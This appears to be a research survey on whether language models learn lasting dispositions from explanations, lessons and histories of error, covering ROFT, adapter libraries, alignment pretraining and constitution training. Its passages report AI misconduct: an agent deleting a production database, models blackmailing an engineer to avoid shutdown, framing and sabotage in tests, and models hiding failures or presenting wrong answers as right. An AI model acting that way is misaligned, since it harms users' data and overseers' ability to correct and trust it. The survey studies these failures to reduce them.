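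The gains on SWE-bench Verified are uncertain. If the evaluations before and after training were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5-point gain would run from about −1 to 11 points, though using the same problems both times probably narrows it. ROFT's lead over reinforcement learning is only six problems and could easily be due to chance. The saving in training time is much clearer. ROFT had reached 49.0 per cent after 1.3 hours, whereas reinforcement learning took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0 per cent.

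### Whether the explanations taught a lesson

Since the model had no explanations in its context when it tried the new problems, any improvement must have come from its weights. But the improvement counts as a lesson-shaped disposition only if it also extends across the relevant cases, exists because of the lesson, and depends on the lesson's content.

Some of the improvement might have come without explanations. When the researchers trained the model to imitate its own earlier attempts, good and bad, it solved 47.0 per cent. When they used a version of ROFT with a fixed set of explanations, written before training began, it solved 48.0 per cent. This comparison is fairer because the imitated attempts were also fixed, and it suggests that the explanations added only about one percentage point.

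The model also explained its successes, so it wasn't learning only from errors. A version that never saw the final test results did as well, at 49.2 per cent, so the agent evidently didn't need to be told that it had failed. It could still see the results of tests it had run itself.

Explanations may also pass on knowledge about software. The one about clashing names teaches how a particular library works as well as a habit of checking related functions. To see which parts of the explanations mattered, the researchers doubled the training weight on different parts and compared the results after one update. Emphasising corrections raised the solve rate by 3.8 points, evidence by 3.6 and reusable lessons by 3.1, each with a standard error of slightly more than 2 points. These results are too close together and too uncertain to show that the lessons were responsible for the improvement.

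Better evidence about failure comes from experiments in which the model trained repeatedly on one task. On three of the four tasks, it began with no successes in 64 attempts, so its first explanations were all about failures. On one of these, its success rate reached 4.5 per cent after 60 updates. If the model had been that good from the start, it would have failed 64 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so it had probably improved. On another, from the Django web framework, the rate never rose above 1.2 per cent. A model with a constant success rate of 1 per cent would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so this result is hardly evidence of learning. The clearest gain was on the fourth task, from 2 successes in 64 attempts to about 16 per cent after 100 updates, but there the model had some successes to explain from the start.

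The researchers also varied what the explanations were about. In one version, they instructed the model to review successful attempts for avoidable work, such as repeated searches, and suggest a more direct approach. After about ten updates, this version took 13 per cent fewer turns per attempt than the ordinary one (41 instead of 47) and used 12 per cent fewer tokens, even though nothing in the training penalised length. This is good evidence that the content of the explanations affected the model's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if explanations that urged more checking also led to longer attempts.

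The researchers also tested whether training on explanations changed the right actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra classified 14,200 steps from earlier attempts as correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked which ones the trained model had become more likely to take. After ten updates, the share of steps that had become more likely was 11 percentage points higher among correct steps than among incorrect ones. With reinforcement learning, it was about one point lower. Nobody independently audited Astra's classifications, but the result suggests that training on explanations of an attempt can affect good and bad actions differently.

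None of these results shows that the model followed a particular lesson, because a benchmark score combines the effects of hundreds of explanations. Nobody checked, for example, whether the model looked at related functions more often after explaining the clash of names. The model also didn't keep improving with further training. Its average reward on the training tasks peaked at about the 18th update and had fallen noticeably by the 40th.

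### Lessons loaded on demand

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Self-Direction that keeps each lesson separate. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did, extracts a lesson and writes up to 24 short examples of how to respond. It then uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can add to the model or remove. Each adapter is about 0.02 per cent of the model's size, and the original weights do not change.

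The software keeps the adapters in a library, each with a description of the task that led to it. Every new task goes first to the unchanged model. If the model fails, the software either finds and loads an adapter from a similar task and lets the agent try again, or has the agent train a new one. If that attempt fails too, the software tries the unchanged model once more.

On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, success rose from 38.8 to 55.8 per cent. Most of the rise could have come from trying again, because the unchanged model solved 49.7 per cent when given three attempts at each question.

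A better test of whether the lessons lasted used 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time, and Kansal and colleagues counted the tasks it solved all three times. It solved 18 (9.7 per cent) with ordinary retries and 35 (18.9 per cent) with Self-Direction. GAIA questions accounted for 13 of the 17 additional tasks, and tasks that involved typing commands into a terminal accounted for one.

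Repeating the same task is also a poor test of how widely a lesson applies. In another experiment, the agent trained 28 adapters on easier GAIA questions and then used them on 86 harder ones. Success rose from 40.7 to 51.2 per cent, while a second attempt without adapters raised it only to 43 per cent. The lessons probably helped beyond the questions that produced them, although the comparison may favour Self-Direction somewhat because its procedure allows a third attempt.

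The agent did worse with a mismatched adapter than with none. So loading just any adapter doesn't produce the benefit, which is some evidence that the content matters. But the result also suggests that the adapters don't limit their lessons to the situations where they apply, and that the software has to do this for them.

That makes it doubtful that the disposition belongs to the model. Suppose the database agent has a backup adapter in its library. Without the adapter, the model has no tendency to make copies, and it gains that tendency only when the software detects a suitable job and loads the adapter. The unaided model lacks the disposition, like the dead wire attached to Martin's fink, because the property that would produce the backup isn't in it yet. The model, library and search software together do have the disposition, as the model and its notes did in the earlier cases.

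Separate software recognises when a lesson applies, based on the description of the task. This makes the lessons different from a person's habits. Habits also wait for cues, and nobody concludes that they belong to something else, but a person's brain both recognises the cue and produces the habit. The PocketOS agent was dealing with a credential problem when it deleted the database, so a search based on that problem might never have found a lesson about deletion. And since the first attempt always goes to the unchanged model, the agent could have deleted the data before the software loaded any lesson.

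### Learning a procedure from its description

ROFT and Self-Direction both start from something the model did. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, studied whether a model can learn to do something it has only read about. They wrote short programs that each turned one whole number into another, and gave them invented names. They trained a model on a program's text, but never on examples of it running. The model then had to work out the program's result from its name and an input.

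Models that trained only on the new programs' text did very badly, even though training had made that text more predictable to them. They did much better if they had first trained on 100 other programs with worked examples of running them. After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right result 37 per cent of the time for programs it had read without worked examples. It had scored zero before training, because the programs were new. The models were still less reliable than when they had the program in view.

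The models that only read resemble Ryle's chess player, who lacks practice in applying maxims to his moves. The first training stage supplied general practice of this kind, which the models then applied to unfamiliar programs. Qwen3.5-4B may have been able to learn from explanations alone because its earlier training had connected descriptions of coding with coding itself, although the ROFT experiments didn't test this.

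A stated procedure can also give a broader ability than examples do. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o some new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When a few shift sizes dominated the training examples, the model did worse on the others. A model trained on the cipher's code performed much more evenly across shift sizes, and training on both worked best. So a written rule about deleting anything might help an agent that had practiced mostly on one brand of database.

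These tests named the procedure the model was meant to use. An agent given a deletion job would also have to notice for itself that the lesson about backups applied. The models also learned better from code than from the same procedure in ordinary English, which is the form lessons usually take.

*SRPO* takes a more direct approach. The model summarises its errors in short "reflection patches", makes new attempts with the patches available, and then trains on those attempts. This training gives the model examples of acting on the lesson, but it also teaches the actions directly. If the database agent learned this way, the lesson would still have helped cause its habit, because without the lesson the agent would have made fewer backups to imitate.

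A description that doesn't change a model's behaviour by itself may still make a later change easier. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots, without showing it anything the chatbots had written. One chatbot, Axolotl, was described as answering in words that begin with vowels. When the researchers then trained the model in steps on answers with more and more such words, it adopted the style more fully than a model that had never read about Axolotl. The comparison model wasn't a matched control, because it hadn't been trained on other material in place of the descriptions. But the result suggests that a model that has only read a maxim might learn the matching habit more quickly from later corrections.

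### Habits learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce a tendency without anyone putting a lesson into words. In the method that the ROFT researchers used for comparison, the model attempts the same task eight times and each attempt gets a reward R. The training then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes the words and commands in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The calculation includes no description of what the better attempts did right. If the database agent made a copy in three of eight practice deletions, and only those three scored well, training would strengthen copying along with whatever else the three had in common.

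If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore can't start from a task where every attempt scores zero, but an explanation gives the model something to train on in that case.

An agent trained by rewards could be the reverse of Ryle's chess player, with the habit but not the maxim, though it might be able to state the maxim afterwards. Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned, and Cook and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can extract general strategies from training examples. If the database agent could describe its own habit of making copies, it would not be the case of habit without maxim that a double dissociation needs. It might still know nothing about the lost database that led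 its developers to penalise careless deletions. Similarly, Claparède's patient could give a reason for her refusal but could not recall the pinprick.

### Whether a model admits failure

Rewards can also leave a disposition largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve a puzzle by combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In most experiments, the models had already learned from examples to say when an attempt had failed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for solving the puzzle.

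The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way 20 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the puzzles and the model's random choices. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. When they didn't admit a failure, they either said nothing about it or presented the wrong answer as correct. Ten of the models admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often, so reinforcement learning had not consistently taught them to admit failure or to hide it.

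Very small differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random choices that followed. The ten resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures. This was the widest result in eight such tests, and the range was usually much narrower.

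Admitting failure may be especially vulnerable to this because admissions occur in failed attempts. When training makes the words of a failed attempt less likely, it suppresses the admission along with the wrong answer. Protecting admissions from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 points on average in three pairs of training runs, but larger experiments didn't show that it reliably reduced the differences between runs.

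The instability extends beyond admissions. The researchers also taught models to write "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in anywhere from none to 90 per cent of answers. When they taught models to use it after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A habit of making backups might also last better if its training examples make clear when a backup is necessary.

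Inserting the blank line that normally came before a report led some models that had stayed silent to admit failure more often. Adding a statement that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make the admissions more consistent. The disposition to admit failure was partly present but depended on a layout cue. Whether an agent admits a mistake may therefore be a poor guide to whether it registered one.

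These were mostly small models on simple puzzles. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, admissions also varied widely across eight training runs, but so did the share of puzzles solved. The results are still a reason to be cautious about the shorter attempts that followed ROFT's explanations about directness. That comparison used one training run for each kind of explanation, so some of the 13 per cent difference might have appeared between two runs with the same kind of explanation. Repeating each version several times would show how much of the difference came from the explanations.

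## Lessons from history and from others' errors

People learn about most dangers from accidents that happened to somebody else. An administrator who reads about the data loss at PocketOS may start making backups even if she has never lost data herself. A language model has been trained on accounts of far more errors than any administrator has read about, including most of the famous ones in history. Can training on an account of an error change what the model tends to do?

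### The argument from past societies

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from the moral errors of past societies that people today are probably guilty of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that implicates many members of a society, and argues that nearly every society in history has unknowingly been guilty of one. Crusaders, conquistadors and slave-owners did terrible things, and he suspects that many of them sincerely thought they were acting well. He thinks people today are in much the same position.

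Williams argues that past moral progress doesn't show that modern societies have corrected all their serious mistakes. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Their progress was real, but they couldn't tell from it how much remained to be made. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects the generation before it to have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

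The argument assumes that people can do wrong while following the moral views of their time, which a relativist would deny. It also rests on an impression of the past from someone who says he is not a historian. Williams has a second argument that needs no history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as a country's high rate of imprisonment, is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

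0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so at least one is more likely than not to be wrong. This complicates any test of a language model, because caution that came from the arithmetic would not depend on the historical record.

The argument's practical implications are less obvious. Williams recommends making errors easier to discover, through research and open argument, and easier to correct, through savings and laws that later generations can change. He thinks that guarding against each possible error separately won't work, because opposite errors are possible (a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few) and nobody can guard against an error that nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible won't work either, because some wrongs are failures to help and a society that did nothing wouldn't learn anything. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861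 but the states never ratified. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. He thinks even the supporters of slavery should have seen that they might turn out to be wrong. He favours sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it.

An AI adviser whose disposition matched the lesson would favour reversible options and consider minority objections before treating a moral question as settled. Suppose a charity asks it to draft a trust deed that binds all future trustees to today's view of which medical treatments are ethical. It would suggest a clause that lets later trustees revise that view, and would set out what dissenting doctors and patients say, even though the charity never mentioned history. A model that could only recite the lesson might explain very well how educated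 people defended slavery, but still draft the deed exactly as asked.

Williams's own proposals show how easily someone can state the lesson and then stray from it. He thinks the search for hidden wrongs could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, and he would contemplate measures including less privacy and less medical care for the dying. He admits that such measures might need reversing one day. A model that adopted his whole programme could recommend drastic changes with the kind of confidence he argues against.

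Developers can apply the lesson to their own documents. Anthropic writes that parts of its constitution for Claude may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and that it intends to keep revising the text. The company's policy is flexible, but that doesn't show that a model trained on the document would recommend flexibility to anyone else.

Even the tendency to recite such lessons can be fragile. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) audited chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Some answers ended with a moral, for example that people must strive for a world where such things never happen again. For two of the three chatbots, the share of answers with a moral varied substantially with the language of the question. For the third, Bing Chat, only 20 to 25 per cent of answers included one. In Kasirzadeh and McGeer's terms, this disposition is not very robust, since asking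 the same question in another language can be enough to stop it from showing.

### When the account passes on the error

A model trained on text first learns what tends to follow what. If the database agent's training text contained a thousand stories in which an agent hits a credential problem and deletes a volume, it might learn that agents delete volumes when they hit credential problems, even if every story were true and meant as a warning.

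Researchers call a version of this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. Behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what a system's developers intend, as when the system deceives them or resists shutdown. Human writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on the risks, is full of such behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on this writing makes a model more misaligned. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the training material about AI.

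One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, written in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one set of documents, AI systems facing high-stakes choices did the right thing, and in the other they did the wrong thing. Both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

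The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of them and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The percentages below show how often each model chose the misaligned option before it was trained as a chatbot.

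| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about aligned AI had a very large effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points, and didn't raise it at all on the held-back scenarios. This result is therefore fairly weak evidence that reading about errors teaches a model to make them. Each of these documents also gave the reasons for the wrong choice, unlike an accident report, so a model that learned to choose wrongly had arguably learned what the documents taught.

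The filtered model is better evidence that a warning can pass on the error it describes. Much of the ordinary text about misaligned AI was written to prevent it. If the model had learned from those warnings as lessons, removing them should have made it choose worse, but its rate of bad choices on the held-back scenarios fell from 40 to 22 per cent. However, the filter removed 9.3 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from removing the warnings.

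A model trained on texts about slave-owning societies is also trained on what their defenders wrote, much of it confident and well argued. To take the lesson from this material, the model has to learn that people can argue confidently and well and still be wrong. If it picks up only their style of argument, it could learn to defend whatever its own society does.

Later training can change the outcome. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on sample conversations and preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about aligned AI then chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to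 a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of initial training, some of the harm lasted.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the same hypothesis for AI agents. Commentary on the results suggests that, in most settings, documents about misaligned AI improved behavior about as much as documents about aligned AI, perhaps because both familiarize the model with the difference between good and bad conduct. It also suggests that neither kind of document brought broad improvement on tests of scheming, in which an agent pursues hidden aims. An account of an error may therefore help, harm or have no effect, depending on the training that follows it.

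All the figures from Tice and colleagues come from choices between two written options. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers poorly predict how a model behaves once it can use tools. It cites a case in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Tice and colleagues accept much of this. Their models were too small to work as agents, and they did only one training run of each kind because training is so expensive.

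### Teaching the reasons

The next experiments dealt with errors that particular AI models had made. In a fictional scenario like the one Sutradhar and Roger used, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train models not to do this, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also used the methods on later models, whose predecessors had made the mistakes.

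The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use them. Training on these lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then produced new responses to the same kind of scenario with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and the role of AI, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses the AI still did the right thing, but it also tended to discuss its values. Training on them brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

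Both sets of transcripts showed good conduct, so the difference must come from something else in the text. The reasons are the obvious candidate, but the instruction also changed the tone of the responses and stressed openness and deference to humans. The experiment therefore controlled well for the action but less well for the lesson.

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. People asked for advice about situations in which they could get what they wanted by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave a considered answer. The model never practised resisting temptation itself, and the conversations involved no tools. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, bringing the rate to about 1 per cent. Claude had rewritten each answer in the dataset to fit the constitution more closely,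 and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. The database agent might also learn more from explaining to worried customers why they should keep copies than from watching another agent make them.

Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate of blackmail and similar acts but did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is loose because the two models differ in other ways. But the audit also supports the conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 had learned not to blackmail engineers in stories of this kind, a narrower lesson than its developers intended.

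Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs on a Haiku-class model, the benefit of training on the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

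The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, like Ryle's chess players. Among the experimental models they compared, those that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But the models had been trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and conduct, so the correlation doesn't show that a model that can recite the document will follow it. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. If dispositions belong to personas, the character called Claude may have learned the lesson more fully than the other characters the same network can play.

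These results come from a developer's tests of its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its constitution works, though it reports failures in the post. For instance, it says that its tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful actions, and that it doesn't fully understand why documents work better than conversations.

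### The same cheese, different reasons

A related experiment comes closer to showing that the content of a reason matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's first training on text and its training on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model reads many synthetic documents about its "model spec", which describes how its developers want it to behave and why.

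In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, which the conversations had never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on political and economic questions.

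This is close to a reversed lesson, because the examples were identical, only the explanation differed, and the resulting tendency followed the explanation. The result held on average across four repetitions of the training. Dretske's rat could not have learned this way, because nothing in its box explained why it should press the bar. But the models were only stating preferences, without having to give anything up, and none of the explanations involved a past error.

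Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that misbehave when facing replacement. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. Reading about the spec and then training on ordinary conversations reduced misaligned behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. A version of deliberative alignment, the method Millière found promising, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. It caught up on Qwen3-32B when given far more training examples, so the main benefit of reading the explanation may be that the model needs fewer examples.

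They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations, and the third used the same extra length for more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations. The PocketOS agent's rule about git commands had no explanation, and adding one might have covered cloud volumes without naming them.

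Li and colleagues worked with openly available models, so other laboratories can check their results. But their study doesn't independently confirm *Teaching Claude Why*, since it comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and the two papers share several authors. Neither study tested what a record of the error adds. To find out, researchers could give two models the same principles and reasons, but give only one an account of how earlier models had resorted to blackmail. Given the results of *Alignment Pretraining*, it isn't obvious which model would behave better.

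### Nine centuries of text

Researchers have also tried to train models on the history of moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral blind spots, and they cited Williams on what those might be. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3 on each century's writing, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past.

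The researchers set three tasks for training methods: keeping an AI's values in line with changing human ones, predicting later values from earlier ones, and avoiding holding people back when humans and AI influence each other. To measure values, they asked each model thousands of moral questions and converted the answers into 19 numbers. Some methods retrained the AI on each century's preferences in turn, while others projected the trend forward and trained the AI on the projection.

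Projecting didn't clearly help. On the task of anticipating later values, the best projecting method scored 29.5 against 23.3 for the best method that only kept up, when both used reinforcement learning. With a different way of training on preferences, keeping up scored slightly higher, 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited degree. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained separately on text from the thirteenth century.

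Even a successful version would teach a different lesson from Williams's. *ProgressGym* scores an AI by how close it comes to the values of later centuries, so following a society's change for the worse would count as progress. Williams doesn't claim to know how morality will change. A model that had learned the trend perfectly might be very confident about what people will think in 2100, and might therefore not leave them free to disagree.

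Training a model on one specific moral correction has the same limit. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests whether documents that express compassion for animals shape a model more broadly than questions and answers with similar content. Williams names the treatment of animals as one possible present catastrophe, and a model could learn to care about it from such documents. But the model might remain just as certain about everything else.

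### A record of good and bad deeds

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, September 2026) uses "moral history" to mean the past of one character in a prompt, so it isn't the missing experiment its title suggests. The researchers asked models to play a character and make a small moral choice. In one case, the model played Alex, who had received €30 by mistake and could return all of it, half or none. Before the choice, the prompt described something good, bad or neutral that Alex had done in the past, unrelated to the money. The researchers didn't train the models on these histories. They compared the probabilities that eight small open models gave to each option, using 120 pairings of a past and a choice set aside for testing.

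A good past made the models more likely to choose well than a bad one did, by between 0.1 percentage points in the least affected model and 15.4 in Gemma 2 9B. The difference was statistically significant in five of the eight models, and most of it came from the good deeds. Bad deeds usually had little effect, although Ministral 8B chose somewhat better after them, as a person trying to make amends might.

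A bare record of wrongdoing had very little effect on whether these models repeated the wrongdoing or avoided it. This is weak evidence about lessons, because the prompts included no moral about the bad deeds and Alex's past had no bearing on the €30. The effect of the good deeds looks more like staying in character. That effect shrank in four models when the same deeds belonged to someone with a different name, which fits this explanation. But in three models the other person's past still shifted the choice, which fits it less well.

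The researchers also averaged the difference in activations between good and neutral histories. Adding this average to the models' activations as they processed a neutral history raised the probability of the best choice by up to 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16. Yetman recommends this kind of check, and it worked much better here than a similar intervention by Basu and colleagues did on medical hazards. In one model, OLMo 2 7B, the activations distinguished a good past from a neutral one in 75 per cent of pairs, but the good past shifted the choice by less than a point. That model represented the character's history but hardly acted on it unless the researchers amplified the representation.

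### A test nobody has published

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a lesson from human history changes what a model does in new cases. The studies of documents and specs used principles or stories about AI, *ProgressGym* measured answers to moral questions, and *Echoes of Deeds* used the pasts of invented characters. A test with notes, like the earlier example with made-up figures, would need few resources. It would show the effect of reminding the model of the lesson, but not what the model had already learned from reading the history.

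To test whether history has shaped a model's dispositions, researchers would need a model that hadn't read that history. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text written up to that year, so it has never read about the Holocaust or either world war. The paper suggests presenting such models with "future" events to see how they react. A tester could go further and train one copy on the history of the twentieth century's moral disasters and another on an equally long and sombre history of earthquakes and epidemics, then ask both to advise on irreversible moral choices. Comparing the 1913 model with a present-day one would be much less useful because, as the paper notes, historical text differs from modern text in vocabulary, style and social values as well as in knowledge.

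The tester would also want to teach the reverse lesson, using an invented history in which confident societies had mostly been right. The document training in *Believe It or Not* could do this, but it worked least well for claims that contradicted what the model had already learned. Even a model trained only on text up to 1913 has learned about slavery and its abolition, so the invented history would have to concern practices and places that do not appear in its training text.
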